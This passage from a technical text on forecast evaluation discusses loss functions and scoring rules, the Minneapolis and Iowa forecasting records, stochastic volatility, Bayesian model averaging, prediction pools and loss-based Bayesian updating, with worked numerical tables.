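The ranking of real forecasts can also depend on the loss function. Patton compared one-year inflation forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters with those from the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, over 136 quarters from 1982 to 2016. The professionals did slightly better under squared error, but the consumers did better under losses that put enough extra weight on errors at high inflation rates. When he compared individual professionals, the ranking of one pair depended on the loss, while another pair kept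 the same order under every loss he tried.

The ranking of density forecasts can also depend on the scoring rule. Patton simulated daily stock returns with a long left tail and compared a normal distribution with the empirical distribution of the last 100 days. The normal distribution scored better when the rule weighted both tails equally, but the empirical one did when the rule concentrated on the left tail. A budget office with a 9-to-1 loss ratio should therefore hesitate to choose a model by its total log score, which rewards accuracy wherever outcomes fall.

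Patton therefore rejects Gneiting's option of naming only a summary, and thinks evaluators should announce the one loss function they will use. His examples support him, since few real forecasters meet all three conditions. His advice is close to the approach of Chamberlain, Geweke and Whiteman, who start from a client's loss, though Patton reaches it without a prior.

### Judging rules outside their own model

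The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the true process lies within the models under discussion. Manski objects to this assumption in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. He distinguishes the state space, which contains every state of the world that the decision maker considers possible, from the model space, which contains only the states that a model allows. Economists defend plug-in decisions by showing that the estimates behave well if the model is correct. Manski wants them to work out how the decisions would perform across the whole state space, including states in which the model is wrong.

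His work with Jeff Dominitz on missing data shows the difference this makes. As an illustration, suppose an office wants to predict whether a randomly chosen firm will pay its tax late, scoring 1 for late and 0 for on time, under squared-error loss. It has replies from 100 firms and knows that a fifth of all firms never reply to surveys. The usual model assumes that the firms that never reply are like the others, so the office would predict the average reply. Dominitz and Manski's midpoint predictor assumes nothing about the firms that never reply. It gives the average reply a weight of 0.8 and the value ½, the middle of the possible range, a weight of 0.2. The table shows the largest regret of each predictor.

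| Predictor | If silent firms are like the others | Whatever silent firms are like |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| Midpoint | 0.0100 | 0.0116 |

Judged within the model, the average reply is four times as good as the midpoint, but its largest regret across the state space is more than three times the midpoint's. Collecting more replies would not help, because the error comes from firms that never reply.

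A Bayesian can reply that the approach does not require a narrow model. The office can put a separate prior on the late-payment rate of the firms that did not respond. With a uniform prior the expected rate is ½, and the forecast is very nearly the midpoint predictor. If officials know that firms in trouble tend to ignore surveys, they can use that knowledge by centring the prior on 0.7, which a rule that guards against every possibility does not allow. The Bayesian can add that Manski's method needs judgement too. He acknowledges that the state space is subjective, and the worst case usually lies at its edge, so widening it slightly can change the rule.

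The disagreement then comes back to Manski's doubt that decision makers can state a credible prior, in this case about what the data do not reveal. The two sides recommend almost the same forecast in this example when officials know nothing about the silent firms. The dispute therefore matters most when officials have a vague suspicion about those firms but cannot put a number on it.

### Where the two camps agree

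Manski and the Bayesians both reject significance tests as a way of making choices. A conventional test keeps the existing option unless the evidence against it is strong, regardless of how much is at stake. In Manski's comparison for medical trials with 145 patients in each of two groups, the largest regret is 0.01 when choosing the treatment with more successes and 0.05 when choosing by a conventional 5% test. An office that adopts a new forecasting method only after a significant Diebold-Mariano test makes the same kind of choice. Unless switching is expensive, the office would do better to use the method with the lower average loss, or to weight the methods by their posterior probabilities.

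Bayesians and frequentists also agree on much of the procedure. Geweke's comparison of models on the later part of the sample and the frequentist's pseudo-real-time experiment both split the data at some date and score only predictions of what came afterwards. Geweke scores them by log density, and the frequentist by the client's loss. The frequentist then attaches a standard error to the difference in scores between models, while the Bayesian converts it into odds.

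Bayesians also have good reason to use the calibration tests. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, compared five models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1976 to 2005 by their predictive likelihoods and evaluated them with the probability integral transform. They describe the first method as inherently Bayesian and the second as inherently frequentist, and they treat the two as complementary.

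Posterior odds compare only the models being considered. Suppose one model gives growth a standard deviation of 1 and another gives it 1.5, but the true value is 2.5. After 20 years, the odds will typically favour the second model by hundreds of billions to one. Its probabilities are still badly wrong. Outcomes fall below its stated 0.10 quantile in 22% of years, so a client who relied on that quantile would face more than twice as many shortfalls as they had agreed to.

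## What the forecasting records in Minneapolis and Iowa show

Geweke and Whiteman review two long-running forecasting operations that issued their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis made plug-in forecasts of the US economy using a VAR with the Minnesota prior, so its record mainly tests the prior. The University of Iowa used a flat prior but otherwise followed the whole procedure, from posterior draws to forecasts for a stated loss, so its record also shows how good the predictive distributions were.

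### Minneapolis, 1980 to 1985

Economists at the Minneapolis bank lost faith in the large economic models of the mid-1970s. As Litterman recalled in *A Statistical Approach to Economic Forecasting* (1985), the models were expensive to run and gave implausibly narrow ranges for future outcomes. Their forecasts also looked unreasonable so often that the staff routinely adjusted the whole path of every important variable. Todd, in *Improving Economic Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregression* (1984), objected that such adjustments mixed data with personal beliefs in a way nobody else could repeat. A prior also brings in the forecaster's beliefs, but the forecaster has to write them down first.

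The bank's first VAR had no prior, and it fitted past data very well but forecast badly. Litterman tested adding a prior in 1979 on a model with seven series and 43 coefficients per equation, and described the results in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions: Five Years of Experience* (1986). He re-estimated the model every quarter from 1971 to 1975 and forecast up to two years ahead. Without a prior, the root mean squared error averaged 1.2 times that of a no-change forecast for output growth and 1.6 times for unemployment. With the prior, both ratios fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. They hardly moved as he varied the prior's overall tightness from 0.1 to 0.5, so the gain did not depend on a precise choice of tightness.

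From May 1980 he published monthly forecasts using a version with six series: real gross national product (GNP), the GNP price index, business investment, unemployment, the Treasury bill rate and the money supply. He never adjusted the results by hand. In the first forecast, unemployment rose from 6.1% to above 11% by the end of 1982, while three leading commercial forecasters (DRI, Chase and Wharton) expected a peak between 7.5% and 8.2%. Unemployment peaked at 10.8% in late 1982.

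Litterman suspected that people who sell forecasts have reason to keep them close to one another's. A commercial forecaster whose model gave 11% in May 1980 might have done better to publish 9%, because a figure far from everyone else's puts credibility at risk. Such a forecaster is not minimising squared error, the loss used in the comparison below. Asked in 1985 about his own bets, Litterman said that he would hardly change the model's figures if his payoff depended on the distance from the outcome, but would behave very differently in a contest against one rival.

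The table covers forecasts made from May 1980 to May 1985. Each cell gives the Minneapolis model's root mean squared error, then that of the most accurate commercial forecaster. Errors are percentages of the actual level, except for unemployment, where they are in percentage points. The first quarter is the one in progress when the forecast came out.

| | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
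| Real GNP | 0.83 / 0.70 | 1.83 / 2.47 | 2.96 / 3.48 |
| GNP price index | 0.49 / 0.34 | 2.97 / 1.33 | 8.03 / 4.21 |
| Nominal GNP | 1.00 / 0.80 | 3.57 / 3.13 | 6.47 / 6.34 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.92 / 1.11 | 1.70 / 1.67 |

The model's current-quarter forecasts were worse for every variable than those of the commercial forecasters, who could use monthly news. About a year ahead, it was better on output and unemployment. It was much worse on prices at every horizon because it kept predicting that inflation would accelerate, which it did not. Its errors on prices and output partly cancelled, so its two-year error for nominal GNP, which combines the two, was smaller than its error for prices alone.

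Five years contain few independent two-year forecasts, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. To estimate how much the model's errors would vary by chance, Litterman generated 100 artificial histories from the estimated model and forecast each one. The model's shortfall on prices was 2.5 to 3.6 of the resulting standard errors, while its advantage on output never exceeded 1.6. The evidence that the model failed on inflation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it succeeded on output.

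Litterman also counted how often each forecaster came closest to the outcome. Over 1,604 forecasts, the model was closest 34.8% of the time, DRI 27.3%, Wharton 21.6% and Chase 16.4%. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the count favours a forecaster whose predictions differ from the others'. Suppose growth is normally distributed with a mean of 3.5% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and three forecasters predict about 3% while a fourth predicts 5%. The fourth has the largest squared error on average but is still closest 40% of the time.

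### Minneapolis after 1985

The Bayesian model's strengths in the table did not hold in every period. In an earlier comparison covering 1976 to 1979, it beat DRI and Chase on inflation at every horizon and lost to DRI on unemployment, the reverse of what happened next. McNees (1990), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, extended the record to the end of 1989 and compared the model with the average of four forecasters who adjusted their models by hand. Over horizons of one to eight quarters, the model's errors were about 12% smaller for unemployment, almost the same for real GNP and 1.8 times as large for inflation. Across all seven variables they were about 15% larger. The model was the most accurate of the five for business investment until early 1985 and the least accurate afterwards.

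The comparison cannot show whether the others did better because of their models or their judgement. McNees therefore collected forecasts from four forecasters (not quite the same group) before and after they adjusted them. The adjustments improved 62% of 841 one-quarter-ahead forecasts. They helped most with interest rates, where current data are available daily, and made forecasts of imports worse.

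The model changed during the decade. Litterman found that adding the value of the dollar and a measure of stock prices would have cut the one-year inflation error by 32% over the previous nine years. He added them but refused to compare the improved model with his competitors' actual forecasts, because he had chosen the new series after seeing what went wrong. The same caution applies to any pseudo-real-time experiment, including the Iowa one below. In *A Nine Variable Probabilistic Macroeconomic Forecasting Model* (1989), Sims described a later version that let the coefficients and the error variance change over time and allowed for non-normal disturbances. It had only 12 free parameters for nine series, because the prior tied the rest together.

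By 1985 the bank was also running a much larger model, with 47 series and about 8,000 coefficients constrained by a prior with nine settings. That summer its forecast for third-quarter growth had a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3.3 points, while the consensus forecast was 3.9%. When people asked how such an uncertain forecast could be useful, Litterman answered that a realistic measure of the uncertainty matters as much as the forecast. The model also forecast growth of 5.9% for 1986, which was about 3.5% according to current official figures.

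Runkle (1990), in *Bad News From a Forecasting Model of the U.S. Economy*, applied the same idea to a bad year. The bank's model had predicted real growth of 3.3% a year for the first three quarters of 1990, but both actual growth and the median forecast in a survey of business economists were below 2%. Inflation was about 4.5%, against a forecast of 3.1%, partly because the model expected energy prices to fall slightly and they rose at an annual rate of 23.5%. Runkle compared these errors with the model's own distribution and found that errors as large occurred at least 30% of the time for growth and 20% for inflation, so the 1990 errors were not unusual by that standard. He also found that the forecasts the model would have made over the previous 21 years were about as accurate as the survey median. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because its forecasts were reconstructed afterwards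 while the survey's were made at the time.

### Iowa's budget forecasts

Iowa's Revenue Estimating Conference must publish its estimates for the current and next fiscal years by 15 December. The governor proposes a budget in January, and the legislature passes spending bills in the spring, mostly for the coming year but sometimes to supplement the current year's spending. The governor appoints the conference's three members. Two have usually been the directors of the state's legislative and executive budget offices, and the third, an outsider, needs the consent of the other two. Before the conference meets, a council of about a dozen business and academic economists advises the governor. The director of the university's institute sits on the council, and the institute sends its forecasts to the council, the conference, the state agencies and the legislature.

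Lewis and Whiteman report that until 1990 a consulting firm supplied the institute with a conventional model of the state economy, which did not forecast revenue. After ending the contract, the institute compared VARs with two or three series and one to four lags in a pseudo-real-time experiment and kept the one that forecast best, a model of revenue and personal income. It repeated the search in 2004 with more than 500 models, and none was measurably better than revenue and income with four lags. Lewis and Whiteman acknowledge that choosing a model this way violates the likelihood principle, but argue that because no VAR is literally true, it is sensible to select for usefulness in forecasting.

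The institute's record is easiest to judge from the distributions behind its loss-ratio forecasts. The table shows forecasts of revenue growth in the fiscal year then under way. The percentile shows where the outcome fell in the institute's distribution, so 50 means the median.

| Made in late | Mean forecast | Standard deviation | Actual growth | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 59 |
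| 1991 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 1992 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 25 |
| 1993 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 23 |
| 1994 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 1995 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 44 |
| 1996 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 1997 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 75 |
| 1998 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 1999 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 77 |
| 2000 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2001 | 3.7 | 1.4 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 2002 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2003 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 76 |
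| 2004 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 5.25 | 97 |

The root mean squared error over the 15 years is 2.6 points. A former state comptroller had told the institute's founders to keep any forecaster who could come within 3%, so the institute passed that test. But the error rose from 1.6 points for forecasts made up to 1997 to 3.4 points for those made afterwards. The typical standard deviation that the institute reported was 1.6 points in the first period, matching its error, and about 1.35 points in the second, so the institute expressed more confidence as its errors grew.

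Five of the 15 outcomes fell below the 5th percentile of the forecast distribution. If the distribution were correct, fewer than one would fall there on average, and the chance of five or more would be about one in 1,600, assuming the years were independent. The forecasts also tended to be too high, with growth below the mean forecast in ten of the 15 years and by 1.3 points on average.

#### How the tests saw the misses

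Lewis and Whiteman ran two tests of whether the percentiles are uniform, with conflicting results. The chi-squared test, which counts the outcomes in each quarter of the distribution, gave a p-value of 0.27. The counts were 7, 3, 2 and 3, with 3.75 expected in each quarter, which is not unusual for so few years. But this test does not distinguish an outcome at the 0th percentile from one at the 23rd.

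The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0.34. The largest gap is at the 6th percentile, where 40% of the outcomes fall at or below that point instead of the expected 6%. With 15 forecasts, a value this large occurs by chance about one time in 20. In a third test, the percentiles are correlated over time (p-value 0.04), as one would expect from the run of low outcomes after 2000.

The forecasts for the following fiscal year look better calibrated, although they are less accurate, with a root mean squared error of 3.5 points. The institute gave them much wider distributions, with standard deviations of up to 4.6 points. Only one of the 14 outcomes fell below the 5th percentile, and neither test rejected uniformity.

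#### What the misses cost a cautious client

A client with a 3-to-1 loss ratio accepts a shortfall in one year out of four. Using the institute's 0.25 quantile for the current fiscal year, this client would have had shortfalls in seven of the 15 years. A client with a 9-to-1 ratio would have had shortfalls in six of the 15 years, instead of the expected one or two.

The 3-to-1 client would still have been right to use the quantile. If we treat each distribution as normal, the 0.25 quantile lies about one point below the mean. Its average loss over the 15 years is 4.0, counting one for each point of surplus and three for each point of shortfall, compared with 5.4 for the mean forecast. If the distributions had been correct, the losses would have been about 1.9 and 2.3. The loss function therefore moved the forecast in the right direction and reduced the loss by about a quarter, but the loss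 was still about twice what it would have been with correct distributions. In hindsight, the client needed a margin of 2.4 points below the mean.

### The failure of 2001

Two of the outcomes were more than four standard deviations below the mean. If the distributions were normal, each had a probability of less than one in 50,000. Lewis and Whiteman say the outcomes were essentially impossible according to the forecasts. A national recession began in March 2001, between the two forecasts.

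For the November 2001 forecast, they found a more specific cause in the data. The state had been collecting some sales tax that belonged to its counties and later passing it on to them. The Department of Revenue estimated these receipts, along with corrections for things such as the number of processing days, and the institute used the adjusted figures. The estimates were badly wrong, overstating revenue for July to September 2001 by about 1.5% of the annual total.

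The VAR magnifies an error of that size enough that it could explain a miss of 5.8 points. A quarter accounts for roughly a quarter of the year's revenue, so 1.5% of the annual total is about 6% of that quarter's receipts. A VAR in the level of revenue bases its forecasts heavily on the latest observation. The year's growth would look 1.5 points too high if the VAR carried none of the excess forward, and 6 points too high if it carried all of it into the remaining three quarters. Lewis and Whiteman report that without the adjustments the outcome would have fallen in the middle half of the distribution.

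The predictive distribution did not allow for this possibility because it conditions on the data as if they were exactly right. The forecaster could have widened the distribution by treating the latest observation as uncertain, but this would have made the model more complicated. The data problem accounts for one of the five extreme outcomes. Lewis and Whiteman offer no comparable explanation for the miss a year earlier, or for those of 1996, 1998 and 2002.

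### Replaying 1995 to 2005

To see whether other methods would have done better, Lewis and Whiteman ran a pseudo-real-time experiment on quarterly revenue. They forecast one to eight quarters ahead from the third quarter of 1995 to the third quarter of 2005. They chose the settings of the Minnesota prior using only forecasts for 1990 to 1995, then kept them fixed.

Two of the methods are plug-in forecasts, one from least squares and one from Litterman's estimates with the Minnesota prior. The other four average over parameter draws, one with a flat prior, one with the Minnesota prior, one with a robust correction and one with entropic tilting. The last two are explained below. The table gives root mean squared errors, roughly in per cent of quarterly revenue, and uses the mean as the forecast for the four averaging methods.

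| Quarters ahead | Least squares, plug-in | Minnesota, plug-in | Flat prior, averaged | Minnesota, averaged | Robust | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 4.21 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 4.15 | 5.23 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.73 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 4.37 | 3.72 | 3.68 | 3.71 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4.73 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 4.61 | 4.59 | 4.67 |
| 6 | 6.93 | 6.57 | 6.52 | 6.42 | 6.49 | 6.56 |
| 8 | 7.79 | 6.70 | 7.83 | 7.71 | 7.77 | 7.95 |

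Lewis and Whiteman conclude that the fully Bayesian forecasts beat both plug-in forecasts at horizons up to a year. Their figures support this for one to three quarters, but at four quarters the Minnesota plug-in forecast is the best of the six, with an error of 4.22 against 4.63 for the flat prior, and its lead is larger at eight quarters. They also say that the 0.25 quantile had smaller errors than the plug-in forecasts, but its root mean squared error was slightly larger than that of least squares at one and two quarters, and larger than that of both plug-in forecasts at four. This comparison matters little, since nobody would choose the 0.25 quantile to minimise squared error. The fair test would have been the 3-to-1 loss, which they did not report.

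The experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the two Minnesota methods also differed in shrinkage. The best overall tightness was 0.3 for the plug-in version and 0.8 for the averaged one, so the plug-in version shrank its coefficients much more. This may be what helped it at long horizons.

#### Why the Minnesota prior added little

Among the methods that average over parameters, the Minnesota prior hardly improved on the flat prior, with gains of at most about 0.1 points. By the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, its forecast distributions were better calibrated one and two quarters ahead but worse at every longer horizon.

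Model size may explain why this result differs from the large gains in Minneapolis. Litterman's model had 43 coefficients per equation, and the Iowa model has 12. In a simulation with six possible predictors, Litterman found that the benefit of a prior depends on how informative the data are. With 13 observations and predictors that explain about a quarter of the variance, the average squared error of the least squares coefficients was almost seven times that of the Bayesian ones. With 31 observations and predictors that explain 97% of the variance, it was 4% higher.

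In Iowa, both versions of the Minnesota prior did best with a weight of 1 on the lags of the other series, so favouring revenue's own past over past income did not improve the forecasts. As shown earlier, the convenient conjugate prior fits the Minnesota prior only when that weight is 1. Lewis and Whiteman could therefore have used it for this model and avoided importance sampling, which left them with an effective sample of between a fifth and a third of their draws.

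#### Entropic tilting

Entropic tilting changes the weights of the parameter draws so that they would have forecast the past better. Lewis and Whiteman start with N draws from the posterior, each with weight πᵢ = 1/N. For each past date t, draw i gives a simulated value yᵢₜ for revenue four quarters later. With new weights πᵢ*, the forecast for that date would have been fₜ = Σᵢ πᵢ* yᵢₜ. They choose the weights that minimise

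½ Σₜ (fₜ − yₜ₊₄)² + ν Σᵢ πᵢ* ln(πᵢ*/πᵢ).

The first term is the squared error of the past forecasts. The second is the relative entropy between the new weights and the old ones, and the penalty ν controls how far the weights may move. Setting the derivative to zero gives

πᵢ* ∝ πᵢ exp[−(1/ν) Σₜ (fₜ − yₜ₊₄) yᵢₜ].

If past forecasts were too high, draws that predicted high values lose weight. The forecasts fₜ depend on the new weights, so the computer has to iterate until the weights and forecasts are consistent with each other.

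Suppose two draws predicted 2% and 6% for one past date, and the outcome was 3%. With equal weights the forecast is 4%. With ν = 4, the method gives the first draw a weight of 62%, which moves the forecast to 3.5% and halves the error.

In Iowa, the method used the previous 20 quarters at each date and halved the errors for those quarters on average. The forecasts for the following quarters barely changed, as the last column of the table shows. This may be partly because each simulated value depends on random shocks as well as the parameters. Reweighting can favour draws whose shocks happened to resemble history, which does not help predict the next year.

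The device makes more sense when the new weights reflect information from outside the model, which the posterior does not already contain. *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts with BVAR Forecasts Using Relative Entropy* uses it this way.

#### Robust forecasts

The robust method applies the multiplier criterion described earlier with squared-error loss, which thickens both tails of the distribution. Lewis and Whiteman gave the imagined opponent as much freedom as their algorithm could handle. Calibration improved at all eight horizons, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic never fell by more than about 0.014, and at eight quarters it was still 0.29. Thickening both tails is poorly suited to these errors, which fell mostly on one side.

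All of these methods still left too many outcomes in the lower tail, but none reproduced the forecasting disaster of 2001. Lewis and Whiteman used the revised data available when they wrote, and with those data the forecast made at the end of the third quarter of 2001 came close to the outcome. To replay the forecasts with the original figures, they would have had to recover them from floppy disks, tape backups and other old media, which they judged too costly. The experiment therefore omits one of the main sources of error in the real record, and its results probably understate how wide the distributions should have been.

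### Letting the variance change

Iowa's VAR assumed that the shocks had the same variance throughout the sample, which began in 1982, just before a long calm period in the US economy. Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, explains why this assumption can make forecasts too wide or too narrow. A model estimated on 1960–2006 would have given forecasts for 2007 that were too wide. The same problem probably hurt Amisano and Geweke's models in the calm years. A model estimated on 1985–2008 would have given forecasts for 2009 that were too narrow. By then the central banks of Canada, England, Norway, South Africa and Sweden were routinely publishing fan charts, which show a whole forecast distribution, so the public could see errors in the width.

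Clark let the variance of each shock drift over time:

log λₜ = log λₜ₋₁ + νₜ,

where λₜ is the variance in quarter t and νₜ is a small normal disturbance. He forecast US output growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate from 1985 to 2008. For output and inflation he used the data as they stood at each date, which avoids the weakness of the Iowa experiment. Compared with models that had constant variances, the models with stochastic volatility gave intervals that contained the outcome much closer to the stated share of the time, and they had better log predictive scores. The point forecasts of the VARs improved too, though that was not the purpose.

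How much stochastic volatility would have helped Iowa depends on the miss. Suppose a forecaster has 73 quarterly errors with a standard deviation of 1 and then makes an error of 4. A model with constant variance gives all 74 errors equal weight, so its estimate of the standard deviation rises only to 1.10. A rule that gives the newest squared error a tenth of the weight, a crude stand-in for stochastic volatility, raises it to 1.58. The institute's standard deviation behaved like the constant-variance estimate. It was 1.3 in November 2000, 1.4 a year later, and 1.2 in November 2002, after two misses of four standard deviations.

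With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1.2, the outcome for the 2002 forecast would have been at about the 12th percentile instead of the 2nd, which is disappointing but not extraordinary. The 2001 forecast would still have failed, because the outcome would have been nearly three standard deviations below the mean. The change would not have improved the forecast of November 2000, because the errors that would have widened the distribution had not happened yet.

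## Forecasting when every model is wrong

The Bayes decision rule has the lowest average loss when the forecaster's distribution Q is also the data-generating process, and no economic model meets that condition. Letting the variance change, as Clark did, corrects one fault and leaves others. Amisano and Geweke checked the calibration of their DSGE model, dynamic factor model and VAR on each of seven US series, and could reject correct calibration at the 5% level in 19 of the 21 cases. For the federal funds rate, the test statistic would be about 8 if the models were correctly calibrated, but it ranged from 979 to 4,179. The main fault was that extreme quarters occurred more often than the models implied. The tests reject somewhat too often because they ignore errors in the estimated parameters, but that cannot account for statistics this large.

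A budget office still has to report a number. It can combine several wrong models, or change what it learns from the data so that a wrong model does less harm.

### Model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as one more unknown. If the candidates are A₁ to Aₙ, the predictive density is

p(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ | Yₜ₋₁) p(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, Aᵢ),

P(Aᵢ | Yₜ₋₁) ∝ P(Aᵢ) p(Yₜ₋₁ | Aᵢ).

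The weights are the models' posterior probabilities, calculated from their marginal likelihoods as before. In the earlier example with growth of 4%, 4% and 0%, they were 43% for the two-state model and 57% for its rival. The probability of 4% growth is now 0.64 under the two-state model and 0.50 under its rival, so the weighted average is 0.56. If one of the candidates is true and the priors are right, no other way of combining them has a lower expected loss.

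Bayesian model averaging can put nearly all the weight on one model even when none of the candidates is true. The log of the odds between two models is the sum of the differences between their log densities, so it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the record. In Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, the dynamic factor model gave each quarter's outcome a density about 8% higher than the DSGE model did, on average, from 1966 to 2010. Over those 179 quarters, this small advantage compounds to odds of 1.7 million to one. Model averaging gave the factor model essentially all the weight from the early 1970s onwards, although that model fails the calibration tests. The odds only compare the models with each other, but the formula converts them into a probability near one that the better model is true.

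Sims (2003), in *Probability Models for Monetary Policy Decisions*, gives a simpler case. An observation X is normally distributed with an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 0.1. One theory holds that μ is 0 and the other that it is 1, and they start with equal probability. The log odds in favour of the second theory are then 100(X − 0.5). At X = 0.50 the odds are even, and at 0.55 they are 148 to 1. At 0.60 they are about 22,000 to 1, although anyone would doubt both theories after seeing an observation four standard deviations below the mean under the favoured theory and six above the mean under the other.

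The calculation is right if one of the theories must be true. But economists usually mean them as rough stand-ins, with 0 representing "μ is small" and 1 representing "μ is what a simple theory predicts". Sims recommends adding models between them. With eleven models at μ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, an observation of 0.60 gives μ = 0.6 a probability of 40%, its two neighbours 24% each, and μ = 1, the original favourite, almost nothing. He takes overwhelming odds for one model as a sign that the collection is badly chosen.

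If every model gets equal prior weight, adding similar models to the set shifts probability towards them. A forecaster who gives equal weight to five similar VARs and one DSGE model has put five sixths of the prior probability on the VARs.

### Prediction pools

A prediction pool also takes a weighted average of the models' predictive densities, but it chooses the weights differently. Geweke and Amisano pick non-negative weights that sum to one and maximise the log score that the combination would have earned in the past:

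Σₜ log [ Σᵢ wᵢ p(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, Aᵢ) ].

Model averaging scores each model separately, whereas a pool scores the mixture. Suppose a budget office has two models for the probability of a crisis next year. Model A always puts it at 1% and model B always puts it at 50%. There have been two crises in the past 20 years. The table shows what the office would conclude from this record and from a record of four crises in 40 years, with equal prior probabilities under model averaging.

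| | Weight on model B | Chance of a crisis next year |
|---|---|---|
| Model averaging, 20 years | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Model averaging, 40 years | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Pool, 20 or 40 years | 18% | 10% |

Model B is much worse than model A, with odds of 87 to 1 against it after 20 years. The pool keeps it because model A makes crises far too unlikely. With more data, the averaged forecast gets worse, while the pool's forecast stays at the observed frequency.

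If a pool has all its weight on model A, shifting a little to model B raises the log score when the ratio of B's density to A's, averaged over past years, is above one. Here the ratio is 50 in the two crisis years and about 0.5 in the other 18, so it averages about 5.5. If model A were true, crises would come in 1% of years and the ratio would average one in the long run, so adding model B would not help. In the long run, a pool therefore puts all its weight on one model if that model is true, and usually spreads it across models if none is.

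*Prediction with Misspecified Models* gives an example with continuous outcomes. The better of its two models assigns a probability below 0.001 to outcomes above 3, which occur about 5% of the time. The worse model is so spread out that it assigns 25% probability to events whose true probability is below 0.001. With 100 observations, the expected log score is −269.1 for the better model and −307.5 for the worse one. Model averaging gives the worse model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The optimal pool gives it a weight of 9% and scores −230.3, close to the true distribution's −225.3.

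The gains on real data can be smaller. With six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 index, over 7,324 trading days from 1976 to 2005, a pool whose weights used only past data beat the best single model by nearly 50 points. That would be overwhelming evidence as a Bayes factor, but it means the pool's predictive density was only about 0.7% higher per day. Three models shared the weight, and the one with the smallest share was the most valuable. Dropping it lowered the pool's score by 31 points, compared with 16 for the model with the largest share.

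#### Three models of the US economy

Amisano and Geweke also pooled the one-quarter-ahead forecasts of their three models for 1966 to 2011. The table gives the total log score and the geometric average density per quarter relative to that of the best single model.

| Forecast | Log score | Density compared with the factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | −1,083.9 | |
| DSGE model | −1,097.0 | 7% lower |
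| VAR in growth rates | −1,122.4 | 19% lower |
| Model averaging | −1,085.0 | 1% lower |
| Pool, weights re-optimised each quarter | −1,043.4 | 25% higher |
| Pool, equal weights | −1,036.7 | 29% higher |

The equally weighted pool raised the density by 42% compared with the average of the three single models. Model averaging did no better than the factor model because it had put effectively all its weight on that model.

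Much of the pool's advantage came from not having to know which model would forecast best in each period. The factor model was best from 1966 to 1984, the VAR from 1985 to 2007 and the DSGE model from 2008 to 2011. A forecaster who knew this in advance and switched at the right dates would have scored −1,052.3, still 15.6 points below the equally weighted pool. From 1985 to 2007, however, the pool scored slightly worse than the VAR alone.

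The models also fail at different times. The factor model did best in the quarters that were hardest for all three, and the VAR did best in the easy ones. Amisano and Geweke compare the factor model to a share that moves against the market, which can be worth holding because it stabilises a portfolio. Removing the factor model from the equally weighted pool lowered the pool's score by 32 points, while removing either of the others lowered it by about 12.

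The optimised weights did worse than equal weights over the full period and in two of the three subperiods. The best fixed weights, calculated from the whole record, were 32%, 30% and 38%, and they would have beaten equal weights by only 0.14 points. A forecaster working in real time has to estimate the weights from a short and noisy record, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain from optimising. This result may partly reflect the choice of models, since all three had already stayed in use at central banks for years. Equal weights would compare less well if the pool included a poor model. The experiment also used revised data, which no forecaster had at the time.

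### Learning from losses instead of likelihoods

Pools leave each model's own posterior alone. A more radical proposal changes the posterior itself. If the model is wrong, the likelihood pulls the parameters towards values that describe the data well overall, which may be poor values for the forecast that the client needs. Loss-based Bayesian prediction replaces the likelihood with a record of past forecast losses:

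p(θ | Y_T) ∝ p(θ) exp[ −ω Σₜ L(xₜ(θ), yₜ) ].

Here xₜ(θ) is the forecast for period t that the model would have produced from earlier data with parameters θ, L is the client's loss, and ω is a positive scale. Parameter values that would have led to large losses get less weight. If L is minus the log of the predictive density and ω is 1, the exponential is the likelihood and the formula reduces to Bayes's rule. Losses add up over time, so a forecaster who updates in two batches reaches the same posterior as one who updates once on all the data.

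Bissiri and coauthors set out the general form of this update in 2016. Rubén Loaiza-Maya, Gael Martin and David Frazier adapted it to forecasting in *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019), where the prior covers a class of predictive models that need not contain the true one. The update also works for the weights of a pool. *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021) argues that when the model is misspecified, the loss-based forecast will often beat the likelihood-based one on the measure it was trained on. *ABC-based Forecasting in State Space Models* (2023) therefore recommends using whichever scoring rule matters for the problem.

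An invented example shows the size of the effect. Revenue growth is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 4 in nine years out of ten and −4 in the tenth. An office models growth as a single normal distribution, fixes the standard deviation at its correct overall value of 2.6, and estimates only the mean from a very long record. One client considers shortfalls three times as bad as surpluses, and another considers them equally bad. The loss-based posterior uses the first client's loss.

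| | Forecast for 3-to-1 client | Expected loss | Forecast for 1-to-1 client | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 1.4 | 3.94 | 3.2 | 1.66 |
| Loss-based posterior | 3.0 | 3.30 | 4.8 | 1.81 |
| True distribution | 3.0 | 3.30 | 3.9 | 1.51 |
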